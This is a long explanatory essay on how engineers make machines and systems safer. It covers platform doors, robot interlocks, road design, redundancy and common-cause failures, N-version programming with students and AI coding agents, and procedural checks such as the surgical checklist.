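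In June 2025, a 34-year-old man died after falling from a SkyTrain platform. Global News' *Grieving B.C. mom wants SkyTrain barriers installed after son falls on track* (2025) quotes TransLink, the transit authority, as saying that platform doors are not currently feasible because of the stations' design and because the doors on its various train models are in different places. TransLink expects to finish a study of the options in 2027. SkyTrain has run driverless trains without platform doors for 40 years, but the Hong Kong and Seoul results suggest that doors would prevent many of the remaining casualties.

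### Robots that stop when a gate opens

Factories also separate people from robot arms, but workers have to enter the robot's area more often than they would a metro track, to clear jams or change tools. The fence around a robot therefore usually has a gate with an interlock.

A typical robot that welds car parts stands inside a fence and works at full speed while the gate is shut. When a worker opens the gate, a switch signals a safety controller, which stops the robot. Shutting the gate again does not restart the robot, since the worker might still be inside. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence. Designers place the button where nobody inside can reach it and where the person pressing it can see the whole fenced area.

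When a worker has to be inside the robot's work area while it moves, for example to teach it a new path, the worker switches it to a manual mode that limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. OSHA assumes, for power presses, that a hand moves more than six times as fast. In manual mode, the robot moves only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in a panic.

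The current international standard for these installations is ISO 10218, whose second part covers robot cells from assembly to dismantling, including maintenance (ISO, 2025). A cell no longer needs a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) explains that a "robot cell" under the new edition is any installation whose safeguards protect people from its risks. Those safeguards can be fences, light curtains, scanners that monitor the floor, or safety functions in the robot itself, such as a limit on its force. A factory without fences is easier to rearrange, and people can work next to the robot, but their safety depends more on sensors and stopping times.

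A fence offers little protection during installation and maintenance, when people have to work inside it. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor who was helping to set it up inside its safety cage. Cutting the power protects people in most such jobs, but not in those that require the robot to move. Employers also do not always cut the power when they could. In South Korea, workplace deaths fell to 113 in the first quarter of 2026, while those in manufacturing rose by 79%, as Kim (2026) reports in *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*. The labour ministry responded to a rise in crush accidents by reminding employers to cut the power during maintenance and repair. These figures cover all kinds of machines and do not separate out deaths involving robots.

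### Warehouses with marked floors

Designers can also change the surroundings so that a simple machine can navigate them. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a company whose warehouse robots find their way by square codes stuck to the floor in a grid. A camera under each robot reads the codes as the robot drives over them, so it can determine its position without interpreting a picture of the warehouse. Central software gives each robot a route and keeps two robots from entering the same square at once. The robot drives under a shelf of standard size, lifts it and carries it to the edge of the grid, where a person takes out the ordered item.

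This warehouse has almost none of the things that would make an ordinary one difficult for a robot. The aisles have no forklifts, the shelves all have the same feet, and people normally stay outside the grid. If a robot can't find the codes, it can safely stop where it is.

The arrangement works as long as the floor matches the plan. An item that falls off a shelf can cover a code or block a route, and a person then has to go in and pick it up. The marked floor needs an additional safeguard whenever someone enters, so Amazon gives these workers a vest that signals their position, and the robots slow down and keep away.

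It is hard to say how many collisions the markings prevent, because the same warehouses also keep people away from the robots. Workers at the edge of the grid no longer walk between shelves, but they may strain their backs and shoulders if shelves arrive faster than they can comfortably unload them.

### Roads where mistakes are survivable

On most roads, nobody can remove the traffic or keep everyone apart. Road engineers who follow the Safe System approach therefore assume that people will make mistakes and that the human body can withstand only limited force. They try to design roads so that the crashes that still happen do not kill or seriously injure anyone. Sweden's parliament adopted this aim in 1997 under the name Vision Zero.

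Speed is central to the approach because of the formula for kinetic energy:

*energy = ½ × mass × speed²*

Slowing a car from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of its kinetic energy. Safe System engineers commonly recommend speeds of at most about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. On faster roads, they want a barrier between opposing traffic.

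Sweden tested that last recommendation on a large scale. *2+1 roads with cable barriers*, a paper on the Swedish road administration's policy, describes a 3,500 km network of wide two-lane roads where almost 100 people died each year in the 1990s. On two-lane roads in general, head-on crashes and cars running off the road caused more than 70% of deaths. These crashes usually began when a driver lost control. Engineers converted many of the wide roads to three lanes, with the middle lane serving each direction in turn for overtaking, and put a cable barrier between the opposing directions, rather than trying to prevent every cause of lost control.

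Deaths per kilometre driven fell by about 80%, to the level of a motorway, according to the same paper. Deaths and severe injuries together fell by 55%. The 80% estimate is based on only 11 deaths after the change, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 90%, which is large even at the low end. Roads with a limit of 110 km/h had 50% more deaths and severe injuries per kilometre driven than those with a limit of 90. A car has 49% more kinetic energy at 110 km/h than at 90, though the close match is probably partly luck.

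Drivers still lose control, but another evaluation, also titled *2+1 roads with cable barriers*, found that some cars that might have collided with oncoming traffic hit the cable instead, with less severe injuries. Each kilometre cost an additional 120,000 kronor a year to maintain, including 80,000 for repairs, and the safety of the repair crews was a major concern. The road also carries about 300 fewer vehicles an hour in each direction than before. Slides by Trafikverket (2019), Sweden's transport agency, put the reduction in motorcyclists' risk at 40–50%, although the cables might be expected to endanger them.

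Roundabouts reduce the risk of another dangerous crash, the high-speed side collision. A driver who misses a red light at an ordinary crossroads can cause one. A roundabout makes everyone slow down and travel in the same direction, so an inattentive driver is more likely to cause a glancing collision at low speed.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the benefit because authorities tend to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad few years, when its record would often have improved anyway. Jensen corrected for this at 332 Danish junctions, using 32 comparison groups, in *Safety effects of converting intersections to roundabouts*. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017) combined 154 estimates from 44 studies, and Trafitec's *Rundkørsler sikkerhed og cyklister* (2023) is another systematic review.

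| Source | Fatal | Injury | Damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen (deaths, injuries and crashes) | −87% | −60% | −16% |
| *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (accidents) | −65% | −40% | Unclear |
| Trafitec (accidents) | Not given | −60% | −25% |

The estimates differ, but in each row the reduction is greatest for the most serious outcome listed, as expected if roundabouts work largely by reducing the energy of crashes.

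Roundabouts do not always make junctions safer for cyclists. In Belgium, injury crashes involving cyclists rose by 48% at junctions in built-up areas after authorities converted them to roundabouts. The risk appears to depend heavily on the layout. In Trafitec's review, the safest design for cyclists was a separate path near the roundabout on which they have to give way to cars, and the least safe was a cycle lane along the roundabout's outer edge. A city that measured only total injuries could miss a rise in cyclist injuries if the total fell.

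### When the surroundings no longer fit

Changing the surroundings can also make the machine harder to change later. SkyTrain's platforms are 80 metres long, and in 2025 TransLink began running 85-metre trains. Because the ends of a stopped train would have blocked the intrusion sensors, workers had to move the sensors at many stations. At a dozen stations they also had to build new walkways for staff crossing the track. They fitted rubber strips to 153 platform ends to close the gap between platform and train, and replaced emergency stairs that were too narrow for the larger number of passengers. TransLink had begun studying the stations in 2019. On a typical night, crews had only two to two and a half hours on the track before preparing it for the morning trains.

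Platform doors would have added another constraint, because they have to line up with the doors of every train that stops there. An operator that installs them early may find it harder to buy a different train 20 years later.

Separation also limits what the machine can do. Metro trains avoid most conflicts with cars and pedestrians because they run on their own tracks, but they can take passengers only to stations. A driverless car can take passengers to their front door, but it has to share the street with other cars and pedestrians.

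## How much safety does technical redundancy add?

Even in well-designed surroundings, a machine's safety still depends on some of its parts. A metro train has its own tracks, but it has to brake before it reaches the train ahead, and a robot behind a fence has to stop when someone opens the gate. If this depends on a single switch or computer, its failure can kill someone, so designers often install a second one. How much safety the second one adds depends mainly on how often both fail together.

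### Two sensors or three

Suppose that a sensor should stop a machine when a person comes too close, but fails to do so on one of every 100 occasions, so that its failure probability *p* is 0.01. The designer adds a second sensor, and either one can stop the machine. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is

*p × p = p² = 0.0001*

For the price of one more sensor, the protection fails 100 times less often.

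A second sensor nearly doubles the number of times the machine stops needlessly, and people who tire of these stops may bypass both sensors. The designer could require both sensors to agree before the machine stops, but then a single failed sensor is enough to keep it running when it should stop.

A majority vote among three sensors avoids this dilemma. If each sensor is right with probability *R*, all three are right with probability *R³*, and exactly two are right with probability *3R²(1 − R)*. The majority is therefore right with probability

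*R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³*

The following table assumes independent errors, a 0.01 probability that a sensor misses a person and a 0.01 probability that it stops the machine needlessly.

| Arrangement | Misses a person | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the machine | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
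| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Majority voting among three parts is more reliable than a single part only if *R*, the probability that each part is right, is more than 0.5. The difference in reliability is *3R² − 2R³ − R*, which equals *R(1 − R)(2R − 1)*. If each part is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

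Almost any new part passes this test, but parts wear out or break. If parts fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, then after about 69% of its average life, each part is more likely to have failed than to be working. From then on, three voting parts are less likely to work than one. The three-part system also fails sooner on average, after five-sixths of a single part's average life. Voting therefore suits short missions, such as a flight, and systems in which technicians soon find and replace a failed part.

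### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied how far this idea can go, in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, allowed for the fact that the voter can err too. If each of three independent inputs is wrong with probability *η* and the voter errs with probability *ε*, the output is wrong with probability

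*ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)*

Even with perfect inputs, the voter's output is wrong with probability *ε*. In a long chain of such votes, the error rate settles slightly above *ε*, at about 10% when *ε* is 8%. If *ε* is one in six or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the output is unrelated to the input.

Von Neumann removed the last voter so that its reliability would no longer limit the system's. In his design, each signal travels on a bundle of many lines and counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. With parts that err once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, one of 5,000 lines about four times in a million, and one of 10,000 lines less than once in a billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between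 errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time.

These calculations prove that one can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, provided each part errs at random with a fixed probability. Von Neumann called that assumption unrealistic, because a part's error probability may change with its inputs, its age and its environment. Even within the model, the design has to shuffle the lines between stages. Otherwise, the lines that carry one part's mistake stay together and outvote the correct ones.

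### Counting the failures that parts share

Redundant parts can share a cause of failure, such as the incorrect wiring diagram on the Nebraska press. Engineers commonly allow for this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain that it divides each part's failures into two groups. A fraction *β* comes from causes that disable all the redundant parts at once, and the rest are independent. For two sensors, either of which can stop the machine, the probability that the protection fails is approximately

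*[(1 − β)p]² + βp*

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 10%, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. This is nearly 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent. The pair is still about nine times less likely to fail than one sensor, but with independent failures it would be 100 times less likely.

| Shared fraction of failures | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors (any one can stop the machine) |
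|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |

When the shared fraction is 10%, adding a third sensor removes only about 7% of the risk that remains with two. Keeping two sensors and reducing the shared fraction to 1% removes more than 80% of that risk. Once a system has one backup, spending money on finding shared causes will therefore usually reduce risk more than buying another backup. The model somewhat overestimates the risk for larger groups, because a real shared cause may disable two of three sensors and spare the third.

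*β* is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a 37-question checklist that gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the action, such as valves. For the logic between them, the range is 0.5% to 5%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary and that improving one or two answers doesn't change the result. Nuclear engineers have better evidence because US plants have reported equipment failures for decades. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of those reports.

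Few other industries have such records, and testing the pair together takes a long time. About 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that one sensor fails less than once in 100 occasions, according to the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. Showing that a pair fails less than once in 10,000 occasions takes about 30,000 such trials. An engineer who instead tests each sensor 300 times and multiplies the two failure rates avoids most of those trials only by assuming that the sensors fail independently.

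### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running three copies gives no protection against them. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes. Some supporters also expected to save money on testing, since no single version would have to be very reliable.

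Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

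Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

Each of the 27 programs was reliable on its own. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99.03%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, only about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

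The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the programs gave wrong answers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the point at the angle's corner either between the other two or at one end. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Every shared fault in the initial analysis involved programs from both universities, so attending different universities did not prevent such overlaps.

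Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson found average failure rates of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 18 times. If failures had been independent, three programs of average quality would have had a failure rate of about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, nearly 500 times better than one program. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 27.

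### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

The students' programs had related failures even though the students worked separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given the explanation that some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ(x)*, the difficulty of input *x*, be the fraction of all the programs people might write for the job that fail on *x*. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is then the average of *θ*.

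Now choose two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability *θ(x)²*. Averaging over all inputs gives

*probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

The first term is the value under independence. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

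For example, suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. A random program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. Even if the programmers worked separately, a failure by one program means that the input is hard, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 0.1% to 10%.

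The example also shows that reliable programs do not necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty, in which the average program failed on 0.02% of inputs. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer who assumed independence would choose five programs but need 17.

Adding programs makes a voting system more likely to fail on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails on it with probability 0.65, and a vote among very many is almost certain to fail. As programs are added, the system's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs that most programs get wrong, rather than zero. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs failed less often than any larger number.

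### Would better programmers have failed independently?

Avizienis and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis as blaming "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". In his view, the method requires strict rules for communication, careful specifications and thorough testing. His group at the University of California, Los Angeles had followed such rules when six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

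Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults in the programs' code, not the times programs failed together. Two different mistakes in different places can make two programs fail on the same input, and voting then fails. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. As for quality, the programs in the 1986 experiment had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

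*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger experiment, in which 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to UCLA's, and the failures again were not independent, which supported their main point.

But the critics were partly right about how much voting can improve reliability. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight control experiment with stricter rules and more testing, in which groups of three programs failed on average about 13 times less often than single programs. For the experiment with 20 versions, Bishop reports only a fourfold improvement, while Knight and Leveson's figures imply a 30-fold one.

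Bishop also suspects that the missile program was close to a worst case because of its logic. It combines many conditions with "or", so the result is true if any one of them is true. A version that gets one condition wrong still produces the right output whenever another condition is true. A mistake can therefore show up only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version, so two versions with unrelated mistakes tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. It refuted the general claim that separate teams produce independent failures, but it did not show how much voting would help with a different program.

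### The same experiment with AI agents

Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one. The students in the 1986 experiment reported spending an average of 48 hours each. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code, can now produce another version for far less. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with agents in place of students.

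The experiment used the original specification and 23 AI models, each running in one of five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model was asked to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts did not produce the required program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were run on a million random inputs.

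| Result in one million tests | Students' programs (27) | AI agents' programs (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| 1–99 failures | 8 | 2 |
| 100–999 failures | 9 | 18 |
| 1,000 failures or more | 4 | 1 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
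| Average failures of three voting programs | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' individual programs failed less often than the students', but their voting groups failed more often. Voting among three programs cut the failure rate about 18-fold for the students but only threefold for the agents. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test inputs and reference programs, but the difference is large.

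Most of the agents' faulty programs contained the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the smallest circle that contains them passes through only two of them. Many programs instead calculated the larger circle that passes through all three. When two programs in a group of three did this, they outvoted the third. The worst groups each failed on 419 inputs.

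Using different languages and agents did not make the programs fail independently. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. If failures were independent, 115 joint failures would be expected in total, but one very poor program inflates that figure, so comparing against it understates the dependence. Among the Pascal programs alone, independence would give about three joint failures, but Ron and colleagues counted 419.

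They nevertheless conclude that the method is useful, since 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Groups of three also failed less on average, but much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that the programs share. The programs by Codex that passed the acceptance tests never failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average group, but a buyer has reason to use voting because they could not have known this in advance.

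Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The wording of two conditions about angles allowed two readings, which give different results once the computer rounds its numbers. But the wrong circle looks more like an error in geometry. Newer models may well make fewer such errors, but by Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the remaining errors will still tend to coincide if they are concentrated on the hardest inputs.

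### When the added safeguard causes the accident

An extra part can also do harm. It may break in a way that damages something else, make the system harder to understand or require maintenance that introduces mistakes. In the earlier example with a shared fraction of 10%, the second sensor reduces the probability of failure by about 0.0089, so it is worth having unless it causes many new problems. The third reduces it by only 0.00008, so the machine is safer with two sensors if the third's wiring and software cause a failure on more than about one in 12,000 occasions.

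The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that if a system has complex interactions and is tightly coupled, several small failures will sooner or later combine into an unforeseen accident. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Safety devices add parts and connections, so they can create new combinations of failures while preventing old ones.

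Additional protection can itself cause an accident, as it did at the Fermi 1 reactor. The designers had placed a metal cone below the core, so that molten fuel would spread out instead of collecting in a mass that could sustain a chain reaction. Late in the project, they covered the cone with zirconium plates as additional protection. The flow of liquid sodium coolant tore one of these plates loose, the plate blocked the coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down and nobody was injured, but the reactor did not return to operation until 1970.

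Fermi 1 does not show that safeguards usually do more harm than good, because investigators can find the broken part when a safeguard causes an accident, but an accident that a safeguard prevents often leaves no record. Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether a particular addition is worthwhile. It does give designers a reason to ask what a new safeguard affects and what happens if the safeguard comes loose, switches on at the wrong time or gives a false reading.

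Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, so that the aircraft's handling at steep angles would meet the regulators' requirements. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of its nose to the airflow, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. A false reading from that sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. The added function created this hazard, and comparing the two sensors' readings would have reduced it.

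After the two crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The computer cannot tell which sensor is wrong, but two are enough because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Other designers have used the same principle. Knight and Leveson explain that two different programs controlled the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310's wings, and that the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much for too long. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed.

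Where it is safe to stop, a pair of programs is also less vulnerable to faulty programs than a voting group of three. If each program has an independent 90% chance of being free of faults, both programs in a pair are faulty 1% of the time, while at least two in a group of three are faulty 2.8% of the time. The pair loses this advantage if the system has to keep working, because when its programs disagree, it can only stop.

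### Keeping backups apart

Engineers who defend redundancy reply to Perrow that they can design against shared failures. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend separating redundant parts, making them different from each other and keeping the design simple.

Separation means that one fire, flood or broken pipe should not reach all the backups. In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and left only one of its dozen emergency diesel generators working. Most of the others, or the electrical equipment they needed, were in basements that flooded. The generator that kept working stood higher up and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, while the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. Reactors 5 and 6 were easier to save because they had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake,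 but they still needed power for cooling. The dozen generators protected the plant much less than a dozen independent ones would have, because one wave could disable nearly all of them.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. A nuclear plant can stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods or by adding boron to the cooling water, and a jammed rod doesn't stop the boron from working. Using two such methods probably adds more safety than having several teams write programs from one specification, because the methods share fewer assumptions than the programs do.

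In theory, diversity can make joint failures even rarer than independence would. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, A and B. If *θ* is the difficulty of an input for each method, then

*probability that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two*

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Bishop found pairs of faults like this in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two never caused errors at the same time. But other pairs in the same programs failed together far more often than chance would explain, and the programmers had not planned either result. The agents' programs in Pascal, Python and Rust show that visible differences do not necessarily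 lead to different failures.

Diversity also conflicts with simplicity. Two makes of sensor need two sets of spare parts and two maintenance manuals. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely. The best combination is therefore often a complicated device with a very simple backup. For example, a computer can control the pressure in a tank, with a spring-loaded relief valve as backup. The valve needs no electricity, software or sensor, so few of the things that could disable the computer would also disable the valve.

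Even the computer and the valve share maintenance staff. Rausand and Lundteigen list common maintenance staff and procedures among the links that allow one cause to disable several parts. A technician who misreads the pressure limit can set both devices too high.

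## Do procedures and second checks make fallible operators safer?

A second technician might notice that the first has misread the pressure limit. Such a check needs no new equipment and can start within days, which makes procedures attractive despite their low place in the hierarchy of controls. But unlike valves, people may change how carefully they work when they know someone else is checking the same thing.

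### How a procedure catches an error

A checklist catches forgotten steps. For example, a surgical team pauses before the first cut, and someone asks aloud whether the patient has had antibiotics. If not, the team can still give them. The pause doesn't help if people answer from habit without checking.

A read-back catches misheard messages. The listener repeats the message, and the speaker checks it against what they meant. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, asked people who received laboratory results by telephone to repeat them. The read-backs exposed 29 errors in 822 calls. The speaker also has to notice and correct a wrong or ambiguous reply. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew repeated their route clearance and added that they were "at take-off". The controller told them to wait, but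 another radio message drowned out most of the instruction. The KLM aircraft hit another jumbo jet on the runway, and 583 people died.

A two-person rule forbids anyone to carry out a dangerous action alone. It protects against sabotage as well as mistakes, unless the two people collude or one stops paying attention. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that such a rule is routine for handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes.

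In an independent double check, two people do the same work separately and then compare results. For example, a second nurse calculates a dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse instead asks "That's five millilitres, right?", the second is likely to agree.

Crew resource management trains a whole team to use what each member knows. Junior members practise stating a concern clearly and repeating it more firmly if nobody responds, and captains practise asking for concerns. NASA and the airlines developed it from 1979, after several crashes in which the crew had the information they needed but did not act on it in time. In one of these, in 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. Ten people died. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001)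 reviewed 58 accounts of this training. It found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better, but it could not establish whether the training prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most studies to measure.

Finally, designers can build a step into the equipment so that the work cannot easily continue without it. With bar-code systems, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns of a mismatch. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital. Errors other than wrong timing affected 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Bar-code scanning is a weaker safeguard than the interlock on a press, because nurses can override the warning. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues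 (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, identified 15 ways nurses got around these systems, for example by scanning a spare copy of a patient's wristband. Many of these workarounds had practical causes, including unreadable codes and empty scanner batteries.

### The surgical checklist

The best-known test of a safety procedure began in 2007, when eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a World Health Organization checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the hospitals adopted it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell by more than a third.

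Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

Both studies compared the same hospitals at different times, so other changes could have affected the results. A randomised trial in Norway reduced this problem with a "stepped-wedge" design, in which groups of surgical staff started using the checklist one after another, in random order, so some were still working without it after others had started. Haugen (2018) reports a large fall in complications and a smaller, statistically uncertain fall in deaths.

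| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen, two hospitals | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 12.4% |

The results for deaths conflict less than they seem to. The eight-hospital percentages correspond to only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. Most of the reduction came from hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The interval excludes anything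 close to a halving, but the observed difference, if real, would save about one life per 1,700 operations, which would be an excellent result for a measure as inexpensive as a checklist.

Ontario's surgeons probably also had less to gain from the checklist. About 61% of the operations were on patients who went home the same day, and one in five was on the eyes. A checklist also cannot add much where people already carry out its steps, and a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), points out that several items, such as monitoring the patient's blood oxygen, had been standard in North America for decades.

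It is also unclear how the checklist helped in the eight hospitals. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But one hospital performed all six for 94% of its patients before and after it adopted the checklist, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must explain that fall. It could be the team briefings, which the study could not measure, or chance, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them. The complication rate fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the staff knew about the study either way.

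### What staff record and what they do

Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, did not believe this. According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he thought the checklist probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used". He also cited a British study in which teams complied with 55% of the checks before surgery and 9% of those after it, and he considered three months too short to see an effect.

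Later video evidence makes Leape's suspicion more plausible. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) recorded 45 operations in Copenhagen and counted an item as done if anyone said it aloud at the right time. By that standard, the teams completed 47% of the items, but their electronic records showed 89%. On average, only about three-quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part. The study covered one operating room, and some staff may have checked items silently, so the gap elsewhere could be smaller.

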